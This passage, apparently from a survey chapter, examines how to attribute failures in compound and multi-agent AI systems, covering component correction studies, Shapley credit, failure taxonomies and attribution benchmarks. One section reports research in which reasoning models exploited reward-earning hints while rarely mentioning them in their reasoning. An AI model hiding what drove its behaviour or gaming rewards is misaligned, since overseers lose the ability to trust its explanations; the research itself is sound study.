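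In another case, correcting one component made the output of the whole worse, which is called a non-monotonic error. The original caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", but the picture showed a keyboard and no computer. The workers removed "computer" from the detector's list, leaving "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", all of them correct. The new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The researchers attribute this to the language model, which gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and so added a person wearing them.

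The effect may also appear in the averages. When the workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, mostly verbs, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. That net loss of seven photographs in 1,000 could be chance variation in the ratings. But captions such as "A woman holding an office" show how a correct verb could make a caption worse when the language model couldn't build a sensible sentence around it. Correcting the whole list raised the average rating for accuracy from 3.67 to 4.04 out of 5 but lowered the average for language from 4.51 to 4.43.

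### Why the average gains nearly add up

The gains from the three separate corrections add up to 10.2 + 1.5 + 15.8 = 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from making all of them together. Someone who had only the separate results could therefore have predicted the joint result quite well, but this does not show that the components worked independently.

Independent corrections should overlap, because some photographs would get a good caption from either of two corrections and can only be rescued once. Correcting the detector left 32.0 of the original 42.2 per cent of captions unsatisfactory, correcting the language model left 40.7, and correcting the reranker left 26.4. If each correction rescued the same share of bad captions whatever the others did, the share still unsatisfactory after all three would be

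42.2 × (32.0/42.2) × (40.7/42.2) × (26.4/42.2) ≈ 19.3 per cent.

About 80.7 per cent would then be satisfactory, six percentage points lower than the experiment found. The corrections must therefore have fixed mostly different photographs, or some photographs must have needed more than one correction.

The reranker's results support this. For 19.2 per cent of the photographs, most workers found no good caption in the top ten, so even perfect reranking could satisfy people in only about 81 per cent of cases. The fully corrected system did better than that, presumably because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better sentences to choose from.

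The sum of the separate gains can also match the joint gain by accident. Suppose correcting either the detector or the reranker would fix the captions of the same ten photographs, and another ten photographs need both corrections. Each separate gain is ten and the joint gain is 20, so the total is right, but adding the separate effects gives the wrong answer for every one of the 20 photographs. Nushi and colleagues tested no pairs of components, so their results don't show how often this happened. The averages would have been a good guide to spending a repair budget on this system, but they don't reliably predict what happens to a particular caption, and a real upgrade would be less perfect than a human correction.

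Predicting whether people will find an individual caption satisfactory is harder, but partly possible. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, used the same system and photographs, grouped the photographs by topic, and trained a decision tree for each group. A decision tree is a sequence of simple questions, such as whether the detector's confidence in the caption's words was above 0.92. Using only information about the components' confidence or the quality of their outputs, the trees were right 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Always guessing "satisfactory" would have been right 57.8 per cent of the time, and individual workers agreed with the majority 84 per cent of the time.

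Some of that success came from how often captions on each topic were satisfactory. Among photographs of desks, 72.4 per cent of captions were satisfactory, so always guessing "satisfactory" would have been almost as accurate as the tree, which was right 73.3 per cent of the time. In a group of photographs that mostly showed men, the tree was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the best constant guess 54.5 per cent, so knowing the state of the parts clearly helped there. But the researchers had to train the trees on ratings of finished captions, so they needed many runs of the whole system before they could predict anything from its parts.

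### Missing specifications

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) attribute the problem with the captions to a lack of specifications. They compare the captioning system with tax software in which one component computes income, another computes deductions, and a third produces the tax return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for its input, so if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is to blame. Nobody can assign blame for the blender this way, because no rule determines which sentences the language model should have made from "blender", "on" and "cake".

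They add that fixing a component in the tax software should never make the whole less correct, though it may expose other bugs. There are exceptions, because two bugs can cancel each other out. Suppose a program in the shop's assistant counts days from dispatch instead of from delivery, which is three days later, and the calculator allows 33 days instead of 30. If someone corrects only the calculator, a customer who writes 29 days after delivery loses her refund. A specification shows the engineer that the calculator is now right and the day counter is wrong, but it doesn't prevent the lost refund.

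Learned components usually come with a measure of accuracy instead of a specification, and accuracies are difficult to combine. If two components are each right in 90 per cent of cases, both are right in between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on how often their errors fall on the same cases. The whole system can be right more often than this if a later component compensates for an earlier one's mistakes, or less often if individually correct outputs produce a wrong result together.

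Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications for ordinary software are informal text, many cover only part of the behaviour, and some exist only in people's heads. Engineers manage because they can usually agree on a specification when a dispute arises. For a learned component, they may disagree about whether a single output is good, and even when they agree, they expect some outputs to be wrong. Learned components therefore differ from ordinary software only in degree. For example, the shop can't completely specify a good reply, but it can require that a reply promise exactly the amount the calculator returned. That partial specification is enough to identify which step turned €68 into €80.

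#### When parts that work alone interfere

Ordinary software also has components that work separately but cause problems when combined, which engineers call a feature interaction. The classic example is a telephone line with both call forwarding and call waiting, which respond to the same incoming call in different ways. Kästner and colleagues also describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the code `[:weather:]` with a weather report, and the other turns `:]` into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Each plugin does what its author intended, and neither author could be expected to think about every other plugin.

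The support assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the shop adds a privacy filter that removes dates from order records before the language model receives them. Both the filter and the model work as intended, but the model can no longer calculate that 17 days have passed since delivery.

Checking for such interactions gets harder as a system grows. Kästner and colleagues mention Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combined 18 learned models. That gives 153 pairs to inspect, and more than 262,000 possible combinations if larger groups can interact too. Interactions through the physical world are even harder to check. Predicting how a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window will jointly affect a room requires knowing the layout of the house and how air moves through it.

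Engineers divide such systems into parts anyway, because nobody can think about everything at once, and most of the time this works. They limit the problems this causes by restricting what each component can change, testing the assembled system, and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, a self-driving car can always adopt the lowest speed that any of its components outputs. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the captioning system's reranker does something similar, but with a rule it learned. It may have learned to rank certain sentences lower because the other components often got them wrong. If so, improving the detector could make some of what the reranker learned obsolete.

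### Do understandable parts make an understandable whole?

Understanding each part of an AI system and how it connects to the next doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. Someone can know how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, how a compiler produces instructions for it, and how to program and train a neural network, and still have no idea how the trained network recognises a cake. This is an argument against plans to make AI systems understandable by dividing them into very small pieces and having people inspect each one. Smaller pieces are easier to understand, but there are more of them to put back together, which is the difficult part.

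The usual reply is that people often build systems they can understand. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and engineers maintain it by working on one part at a time. The transistor example shows that understanding the parts doesn't always explain the whole, but engineers can choose arrangements in which it does. They need interfaces that let them ignore most of what happens inside a part, which is roughly the condition Simon described for nearly decomposable systems. Sceptics answer that our understanding of huge software projects is quite shallow, and that it is good enough for maintenance but doesn't provide the guarantees that someone worried about a dangerous AI system would want.

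Both sides agree that good interfaces help, so much of the dispute over compound AI systems is about whether natural language is a good interface. People rarely disagree about what "tree" means, but clients often fail to explain to a supplier what they want. In the support assistant, it is easy to list what might go wrong with the calculator's three input values, but the checker receives a free-text draft, which could contain almost anything. I expect the optimists to be right about the calculator and the sceptics to have the better case about the drafter.

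The transistor argument is weaker against descriptions of designed parts than it first seems. A trained network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and no description of transistors or wiring includes them. The engineer in the example therefore lacked information about the parts as well as about how they combine. A description of the assistant that mentions "a language model" without further detail lacks both too.

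Zhu and colleagues point out that even when every part of a system has an explanation, the explanations can be hard to combine. A map of the pixels that influenced an image model, a set of weights on words and a log of tool calls use different units, so an engineer can't add up or compare these explanations to find out which part mattered most. The paper argues from the structure of agentic systems that some of their failures can't be explained by adding up the explanations of their parts, but it doesn't test this by experiment.

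### Giving each module a share of the credit

A common way to put components on one scale is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Let *N* be a set of *n* components, and let *v*(*S*) be the system's score when only the components in the set *S* are present. The share of component *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

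where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In words, one adds the components in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when *i* arrives, and takes the average. The shares always add up to the difference between the full system's score and the empty one's.

The Shapley value handles cases where removing one component at a time gives misleading scores. If two components back each other up, and either is enough to produce a gain of ten points, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. If both are necessary, removing either loses all ten points, so each scores ten and the scores add up to 20, twice the actual gain. The Shapley value of each component is five points in both cases.

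Zhu and colleagues object that the method fails for agents. It requires a score for every subset of components, but most subsets of an agent's components are "undefined or trivially unsuccessful", because without perception, for example, the planner has nothing to plan with. Trivial failure is the weaker objection, since a subset that fails can still be scored as zero. If the shop's retriever, language model and calculator must all be present for any refund to be right, each receives a third of the credit. This result can be calculated but is almost useless, because a brilliant retriever and a barely adequate one would both receive a third.

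#### Replacing modules instead of removing them

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, avoided the missing subsets by never removing anything. Their agents had modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. By default, a small model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four. The researchers then replaced it with another model in every possible selection of modules, which gave 2⁴ = 16 versions, all of them able to run. These are some of the results for algebra problems when the replacement was Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

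| Modules using the replacement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and reflection | 21.2% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |

So Zhu and colleagues' objection applies to removal but not to replacement. However, with replacement, a module's share measures only how much the system gains when a particular model takes the place of a particular default in that module. A planning module could be essential and still have a share near zero if the default already planned well enough.

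The choice of default therefore matters. Yang and colleagues repeated one task, on cooperating robots, with GPT-3.5 as the default and checked whether pairs of replacement models kept the same order. The order held for 92 per cent of pairs for reasoning, 86 per cent for action, 72 per cent for planning and 58 per cent for reflection. They call the method robust for most modules. That is fair for reasoning and action, but the rankings for reflection mean very little, because chance alone would give 50 per cent.

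If the shares describe the modules well, they should predict which combinations work. Yang and colleagues used them to choose the best combination of modules for each of seven tasks, then compared it with agents that used one model throughout. The combination beat every single-model agent on four tasks and equalled the best on two. On the seventh, mathematics, it solved 83.8 per cent of the problems, while Qwen 2.5 32B alone solved 86.6 per cent. The shares were a useful guide to choosing modules, but the paper's claim that high-value modules "consistently" improve performance when combined is too strong.

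#### Respecting dependencies

Removing parts can also work if researchers test only the combinations that make sense. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided credit among the rules, examples and scripts in an agent's skill file, which tells the agent how to do a type of task. They added pieces only in orders that kept the document coherent, so that no rule referred to a missing script. They also repeated the measurement with neutral filler in place of the missing pieces, to separate the value of a piece's content from the effect of making the document longer.

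Across four benchmarks, the shares added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the gain from the skill's content, while the effects of removing one piece at a time added up to between −10 and 4.4 times the gain. Shares that add up to the gain aren't necessarily right for each piece, because the contributions of pieces added one after another must sum to the total by arithmetic, apart from sampling error and the researchers' practice of stopping early once the score was close to the full skill's.

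Li and colleagues got better evidence by deleting the pieces with the lowest shares first. Performance held up better than when they chose deletions by the effect of removing each piece alone, by a language model's judgement or at random. In one spreadsheet skill, removing either of two pieces alone had little effect, but removing both clearly lowered the score. The agent ran on GPT-5.5, so this kind of redundancy isn't confined to older models. The same approach might suit an agent's modules if they can be added in several different orders. If each module needs the one before it, only one order is possible, so there are no results from different orders to average.

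All these methods need many runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes calculating shares from a single run by tracing the output back through the steps that led to it. A language model judges which earlier statements produced which later ones. This takes much less computation, and the paper proves that the result equals the ordinary Shapley value under standard conditions. In practice, the shares can be no more accurate than the model's judgements about causes.

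### Better parts and worse agents

The planning result in the algebra table is a non-monotonic error in an agent. The paper describes 18.4 per cent as an improvement, but it is 3.2 points below the default. The same researchers found a larger example in ordering airline tickets. When they replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one in all four modules, the score fell from 19.9 to 1.6 per cent. Replacing the model in the reasoning module accounted for a gain of 8.9 points, while replacing it in the action module accounted for a loss of 27.5. A prediction based on the models' general abilities would have got even the direction of the change wrong. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* likewise attributed a small loss on financial questions to a stronger planner.

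Adding components can make performance worse, too. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional components around Llama 3.1 8B, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. With tool use alone, the agent's answers scored an average of 0.233 out of 1 over ten repetitions. With all five components, they scored 0.177. In repeated tests, six of the larger combinations all scored lower than tool use alone, four of them by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss could be smaller with a current model, because the small 2024 model in this experiment may have struggled with the longer instructions.

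Adding components can lower a stronger model's score too. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), o3-mini by itself scored 87 per cent on competition mathematics problems and 79 per cent on difficult science questions, an average of 83. An agent that could delegate problems to o3-mini averaged 76. In many runs, the main agent simply passed the problem to o3-mini. The paper suggests, without testing this, that the extra components interrupted a line of reasoning that o3-mini had learned to follow without them.

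These cases don't show that improving a part normally harms the whole. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assigned different models to different modules and found that the whole system often performed no worse when a module got better at its own job. The method assumes this and improves one module at a time, with reported gains of 5 to 70 per cent over using the same model everywhere. The result may differ from the ticket agent's because a model with higher general ability can still be worse at a particular module's job, for instance if it writes good answers but gives poor feedback on them. Measuring each module at its own job avoids some of the surprises, though it wouldn't have helped with the teddy bear, where the detector's list really had improved.

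*Optimas* (2025) tries to address that remaining problem by learning a separate measure for each component, designed so that raising a component's score also raises the performance of the whole system. The corrected word list for the teddy bear should then score lower than the original, because it led to a worse caption. Engineers can improve components separately and run the full system less often. But a component's score now shows whether its output suits the other components as they are, not whether the output is correct. If the shop replaced its language model, it would have to check whether the old scores still applied.

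## Can the cause of a failure be read from the system's record?

Engineers can rarely investigate a failed run by correcting every component by hand, as researchers did with the captioning system, so they usually start from the trace. Failure attribution means naming the component and the step responsible for the failure. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that this takes several minutes to tens of minutes per trace. One reason it is slow is that errors spread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can pass through several rounds of interaction, making it hard to see where the failure began.

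Most of this research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents exchange messages and call tools. Some of it classifies failures by type, and some tries to locate them.

### Types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a list of failure types called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without deciding beforehand what to look for, and continued until further traces revealed no new kinds of failure. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The final list has 14 failure modes in three categories:

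- *System design issues* include ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps and not recognising that the task is complete.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.
- *Task verification* includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

Three annotators then labelled 15 traces, five at a time. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. That figure is inflated because the annotators had just settled the definitions together. The 0.79 measured on two systems that weren't used to develop the definitions is a better guide to how well annotators agree.

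OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces. It agreed with the human experts on 94 per cent of labels, but most failure modes are absent from most traces, and the published figures imply that a model that never reported any failure would have scored about 84 per cent. More usefully, o1 found 77 per cent of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83 per cent of the failures it reported.

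Repeating steps had a prevalence of 15.7 per cent, missing the end of the task 12.4 per cent, and disobeying the task's requirements 11.8 per cent. Disobeying an assigned role was rare, at 1.5 per cent, which fits the earlier evidence that agents mostly keep to their roles. These percentages come from systems running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may not hold for newer ones.

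A MAST label describes what happened in a run, but the labelled behaviour may not have caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful traces from three models. With Gemini-3-Flash, a wrong result passed verification in 66 per cent of failed traces and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent, so the label for this behaviour is weak evidence that a run failed, and even weaker evidence that the bad check caused the failure.

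Changing the system gives better evidence of a failure's cause than reading its record. In ChatDev, whose agents have the job titles of a software company, the chief product officer agent could end a conversation without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive agent the final say, and report that this contributed to a 9.4 per cent increase in the success rate.

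MAST doesn't cover every kind of system equally well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that its categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its context private, three of MAST's failure modes don't occur, including step repetition and loss of conversation history. Such systems also fail in ways MAST doesn't cover, such as when an agent's capability goes undiscovered.

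Classifying a failure can also take judgement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) easily classified one failure as inadequate checking, because the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without verifying that the earlier evidence had any substance. But it found no single MAST label for another, in which agents trying to reach a consensus were drawn towards a midpoint.

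### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for locating failures. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Of these logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, which was built by hand, and the rest come from 126 automatically generated systems, one log each. Three annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log and gave a reason. They were uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

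The benchmark defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have rescued the run. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let *τᵢ* be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step *i*. The decisive step is then

*d* = min {*i* : *Z*(*τᵢ*) = 0}.

The annotators didn't correct the steps and rerun the systems, so the benchmark's "correct" answers are expert judgements about what would have happened if they had.

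In the original tests, the best method for identifying the agent that caused the failure was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the automatically generated systems, which have shorter logs, a random guess finds the right step 19.1 per cent of the time. A language model given the whole log at once, but not the correct answer to the task, found it 15.9 per cent of the time.

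### One invented fact, two culprits

Suppose the online shop replaces its retriever with a research agent that reads the policy documents and summarises them. A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones after 40 days. At step 4, the research agent invents a rule that opened goods can be returned within 60 days. At step 5, the drafting agent uses this rule and drafts a reply saying she can return them. At step 6, the checker, whose job is to compare each draft with the policy documents, approves the reply.

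Under the Who&When definition, the engineer looks for corrections that would have made the run succeed. The final reply would have been right if the research agent had reported the real 30-day limit, or if the checker had rejected the draft and the drafter had then corrected it. Since both corrections work, the engineer selects the earlier one and holds the research agent responsible.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

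*d′* = min {*t* : *Z*(*c*) = 1 for every possible continuation *c* after step *t*}.

Their example has the same structure as the shop's. One agent invents a fact at step *t*, and a verifier that should catch such errors misses it at step *t* + 2. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the system could still have recovered until that step. By this rule, the shop's checker is responsible.

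Both definitions fit the same account of the run, in which the research agent invented a rule and the checker missed it. They differ on which mistake to count as the cause when avoiding either one would have prevented the failure.

The word "inevitable" is less exact than the formula suggests. The drafter might happen to notice the invented rule on one run in a thousand. Taken literally, failure would then be inevitable only once the reply had gone out. In practice, Chen and colleagues count a chance of recovery only when a later component is explicitly responsible for checking and correcting the mistake. Their answer therefore depends on the role that someone assigned to the checker:

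| The checker's job | Earliest correction that rescues the run | TraceElephant's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the draft with the policy documents | Research agent, step 4 | Checker, step 6 |
| Check only spelling and tone | Research agent, step 4 | Research agent, step 4 |
| "Review the reply", with no further instruction | Research agent, step 4 | Unclear |
| Compare the draft with the policy documents, which the controlling program never sends | Research agent, step 4 | Checker by the wording of the rule, though it couldn't have done the job |

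The agents' messages could be identical in all four rows. To apply TraceElephant's rule, the engineer needs the checker's specification as well as its output, and a role label such as "checker" is a poor substitute for that specification. The last row fits neither definition well, because both require choosing a step that some agent took. The best repair would be to send the checker the documents, but the person who forgot to do so doesn't appear in the log.

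Other researchers mix the two rules. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, give a hallucinated fact as an example of a root cause and treat later errors based on it as symptoms. But they assign no responsibility for an error that a later step corrected. TraceElephant's rule also excuses an error that a later component should have caught.

An engineer repairing the assistant would do well to record both steps, because improving the research agent would prevent this mistake and improving the checker might catch other mistakes too. Which step is labelled as the cause matters more when comparing benchmark scores. A method that always traced a false statement to its first appearance would get this case right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant.

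### Failures with several causes

Both definitions attribute a failure to one step, but a run can fail for two separate reasons. Suppose the research agent invents the 60-day rule and another agent miscalculates the refund. Correcting either error leaves the other in the reply, so no single correction makes the run succeed. There is then no *i* with *Z*(*τᵢ*) = 0, and the Who&When definition doesn't identify any step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for one decisive cause and that they haven't tested it on failures that build up from several small deviations.

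Two agents can also share responsibility for a failure to communicate. In one trace that Cemri and colleagues describe, a phone agent knew the required format for a username but didn't tell the supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and repeated failed logins ended the task. The researchers label this as information withholding by the phone agent, though the supervisor could also have prevented the failure by asking.

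Instructions cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues discuss a task that required a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator gave instructions at step 14, a web-browsing agent acted on them without applying this condition at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. In the example's caption, they write that the orchestrator marked the condition and the browsing agent overlooked it. In the main text, they write that it is unclear whether the orchestrator omitted something or the browsing agent was negligent. If they can describe their own example in both ways, two annotators could easily label it differently.

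*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) allows a run to have several pairs of agent and error. The method first checks whether each type of error occurred anywhere in the trace, then identifies which agents were responsible. This order suits errors that can be seen only by comparing the logs of two or more agents, such as a failure to coordinate. The method can also return "neutral" when the evidence is too weak to confirm or rule out an error. That option seems sensible for any attribution method, because a forced choice hides how uncertain the evidence is.

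Such failures resemble the one in the captioning system, where three components contributed to the blender error. A benchmark with one correct answer per run can still be useful for comparing methods, but an answer that names one agent doesn't prove that the others worked correctly.

### The best results of 2026

Newer methods correctly identify the agent that caused a failure in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, but they find the exact step much less often.

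Wang and colleagues turn the log into a causal graph before looking for the error. A language model divides the run into sub-tasks, records what each agent observed, thought and did, and what resulted, and draws arrows where one step used another's output. It then writes a standard for each sub-task, stating the goal, the evidence that needed checking and what would count as success. The method works backwards from the sub-tasks that failed their standard to the agents and steps inside them, and checks whether the error began at each candidate step or came from an earlier one. The standards can serve as specifications where nobody wrote any before the run.

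In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first find the step where the failure became visible, then trace the information used in that step back through the log. A language model marks where each deviation began, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. They search separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

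FAMAS, a method from 2025, runs the failed task repeatedly and uses statistics to find the steps associated with failure. It requires the correct answer to the task. The other two methods can work without that answer, which is closer to the situation of a shop that doesn't know what its assistant should have written.

| Who&When logs | Method | Given the correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
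|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 from the hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Wang and colleagues | No | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| | Wang and colleagues | Yes | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| | FAMAS | Yes | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| 126 from generated systems | Liao and colleagues | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | Wang and colleagues | No | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| | Wang and colleagues | Yes | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| | FAMAS | Yes | 55.6% | 23.8% |

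Across both sets, Liao and colleagues' method finds the right step in 82 of the 184 logs, or 45 per cent. This is a large improvement on the original results, but some differences between recent methods are tiny. For finding the right step in the hand-built system's logs, Liao and colleagues' method leads Wang and colleagues' by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58.

Specially trained models can do better on other data. On the TracerTraj benchmark, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained named the right agent in 81.0 per cent of cases and the right step in 63.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was only given a prompt, scored 54.3 and 32.7 per cent. The benchmark differs from Who&When, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table. The trained model's accuracy in naming the step ranged from 52.8 per cent on programming tasks to 74.6 per cent on mathematics.

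#### What each component received

The clearest lesson comes from TraceElephant, which has 220 failed traces from three systems. Unlike the logs in Who&When, they record what each component received as well as what it produced. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o these traces and the correct answers to the tasks, then removed parts of the record:

| Information in the trace | Right agent | Right step |
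|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or its configuration | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

An engineer often needs a step's inputs as well as its outputs to tell whether that step caused a failure. If the log of the shop's assistant contains only the drafter's wrong reply, the engineer can't tell whether the drafter received a wrong rule or misread a right one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, logs of outputs alone are too ambiguous to attribute the failure reliably.

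Three expert annotators labelled the TraceElephant runs. Before discussing uncertain cases, they agreed more about which agent caused the failure (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72, on the same scale as kappa) than about which step did (0.64). The team divided the traces among the annotators, so it is unclear how many traces these figures cover. Even experts with full traces disagreed about the step, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the question itself.

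Early mistakes were particularly hard to find. In traces from Magentic-One, the method found the faulty step 52 per cent of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8 per cent when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no obvious trouble until much later. This significantly limits the method's usefulness to a company that wants to improve its planner.

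#### Reruns and graphs

Rerunning part of a system should in principle be the best test, because the definitions concern what would have happened. In TraceElephant, it raised accuracy only from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent for identifying the agent at fault, and from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent for identifying the step, a gain of about seven traces. The method selected up to three possible causes, replayed the run to each suspected step and changed the input to steer the component away from its mistake. It then checked only the next three steps. An improvement over those steps is evidence of a local fault, but it doesn't show that the correction would have prevented the failure.

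Chen and colleagues stopped there because, in their experience, many failures came from the design of the whole system, and a correction might not make a long run succeed. That is a sensible reason for a short test, but it also suggests that many failed runs may not be fixable by correcting a single step.

Repeated full runs helped FAMAS with the long logs from the hand-built system. It found the right step in those logs more often than any other method in the table, but used nearly eight times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as Wang and colleagues' method. It did poorly on the shorter logs.

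When Wang and colleagues gave a model the causal graph without the rest of their method, it found the right step in 19.0 per cent of the long logs, up from 5.2 per cent when it read the whole log at once. But its success at naming the agent fell from 50.0 to 37.9 per cent. They suggest that the model couldn't make good use of so much structure without guidance. A language model draws the graph's arrows, and a mistaken arrow can send the search to the wrong place.

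Many of these experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none used the strongest models now available. But newer models don't always do better. Liao and colleagues' method scored lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts suited GPT-4o best.

Some of the apparent skill may also come from learning a benchmark's conventions. When several repairs each seem able to rescue a run, Liao and colleagues' method uses preset rules to decide which agent to blame, such as the one that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. The method will score well if the annotators followed similar rules, but another engineer could reasonably blame a different agent.

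### Do the messages show what drove the behaviour?

Traces often include text in which a model seems to explain itself, such as the reasoning it writes before calling a tool, and attribution methods use this text. For example, when agents are stuck in a loop, Wang and colleagues' method holds the planner responsible if its thoughts or commands stay the same despite repeated errors. It holds the executor responsible if the planner proposes real changes and the executor still fails. The executor receives the commands, so they can affect it directly, but the thoughts are useful evidence only if they reflect what determined the commands.

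Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reasoning text in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

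Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

The models were from early 2025, and the hints were artificial. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it may need to write out a long calculation to get it right. The experiments therefore show that reasoning text can omit a decisive influence, but not that it is generally unrelated to behaviour. An influence mentioned in a trace is worth investigating, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that there was no influence.

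*Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning text in a pipeline of several language models that guides people through tasks. In its early findings, the reasoning alone neither improved the system's outputs nor helped users understand the system or achieve their goals. If one model's reasoning becomes part of the next model's input, a plausible but false explanation can mislead the engineer and also cause errors in the next model's output.

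In their 2026 work on TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues argue that the main gap in older logs is missing inputs rather than missing reasoning. These inputs are the role prompt, the history that the component could see, and any tool results inserted into its prompt. Their experiment supports recording the inputs, but they didn't measure what happens when the reasoning text is removed.

Messages between agents differ from private reasoning because the next component receives them. If the invented 60-day rule appears in the drafter's recorded input, it certainly reached the drafter, but the drafter may not have used it. In the mathematics teams described earlier, useful criticism from a specialised reviewer changed the next answer only 34 per cent of the time. A message may also contain a false account of how its sender arrived at it. The research agent might write "According to the policy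 documents, the limit is 60 days" without having opened any of them.

### What a log establishes

For the original run with the €80 headphones, a complete log would support some claims directly and others only as guesses:

| Entry in the log | What it establishes | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A request to the calculator with the values 80, 17 and "opened" | The model requested the tool with these values | The model took "opened" from the customer's message |
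| The calculator's result, 68 | The calculator returned this figure | The model copied it into the draft |
| The policy passages in the drafter's input | The drafter could have used them | They determined what it wrote |
| The text "She opened the box, so the deduction applies" before the request | The model produced these words before the request | This consideration led to the request |
| The checker's output, "approve" | The program had permission to send the reply | The checker compared the two amounts |

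Even the middle column depends on how the log was made. In TraceElephant, a separate program sits between the agents and their models and copies every request and response, so the record of model calls doesn't rely on the agents' accounts of what they did. But the agents' names come from patterns in the text, such as "Planner:" at the start of a message. This method might name the wrong agent when one agent quotes another's message in this format.

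Step numbers also depend on what is counted as a step. Who&When divides Magentic-One's selection of the next speaker into several steps but leaves out the equivalent process for the generated systems. "The failure happened at step 12" can therefore mean different things in two logs of similar runs.

A log can be very useful for refuting an explanation. If the research agent writes that it consulted the policy documents, but a complete log contains no search and no policy text in the agent's input, the statement is false. If the log does contain the policy text in the agent's input, the agent could have used it. To find out whether it did, the engineer could change the limit in that text, as she changed the calculator's figure earlier, and compare the summaries.

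## How are deployed systems documented, and what did investigations of their failures find?

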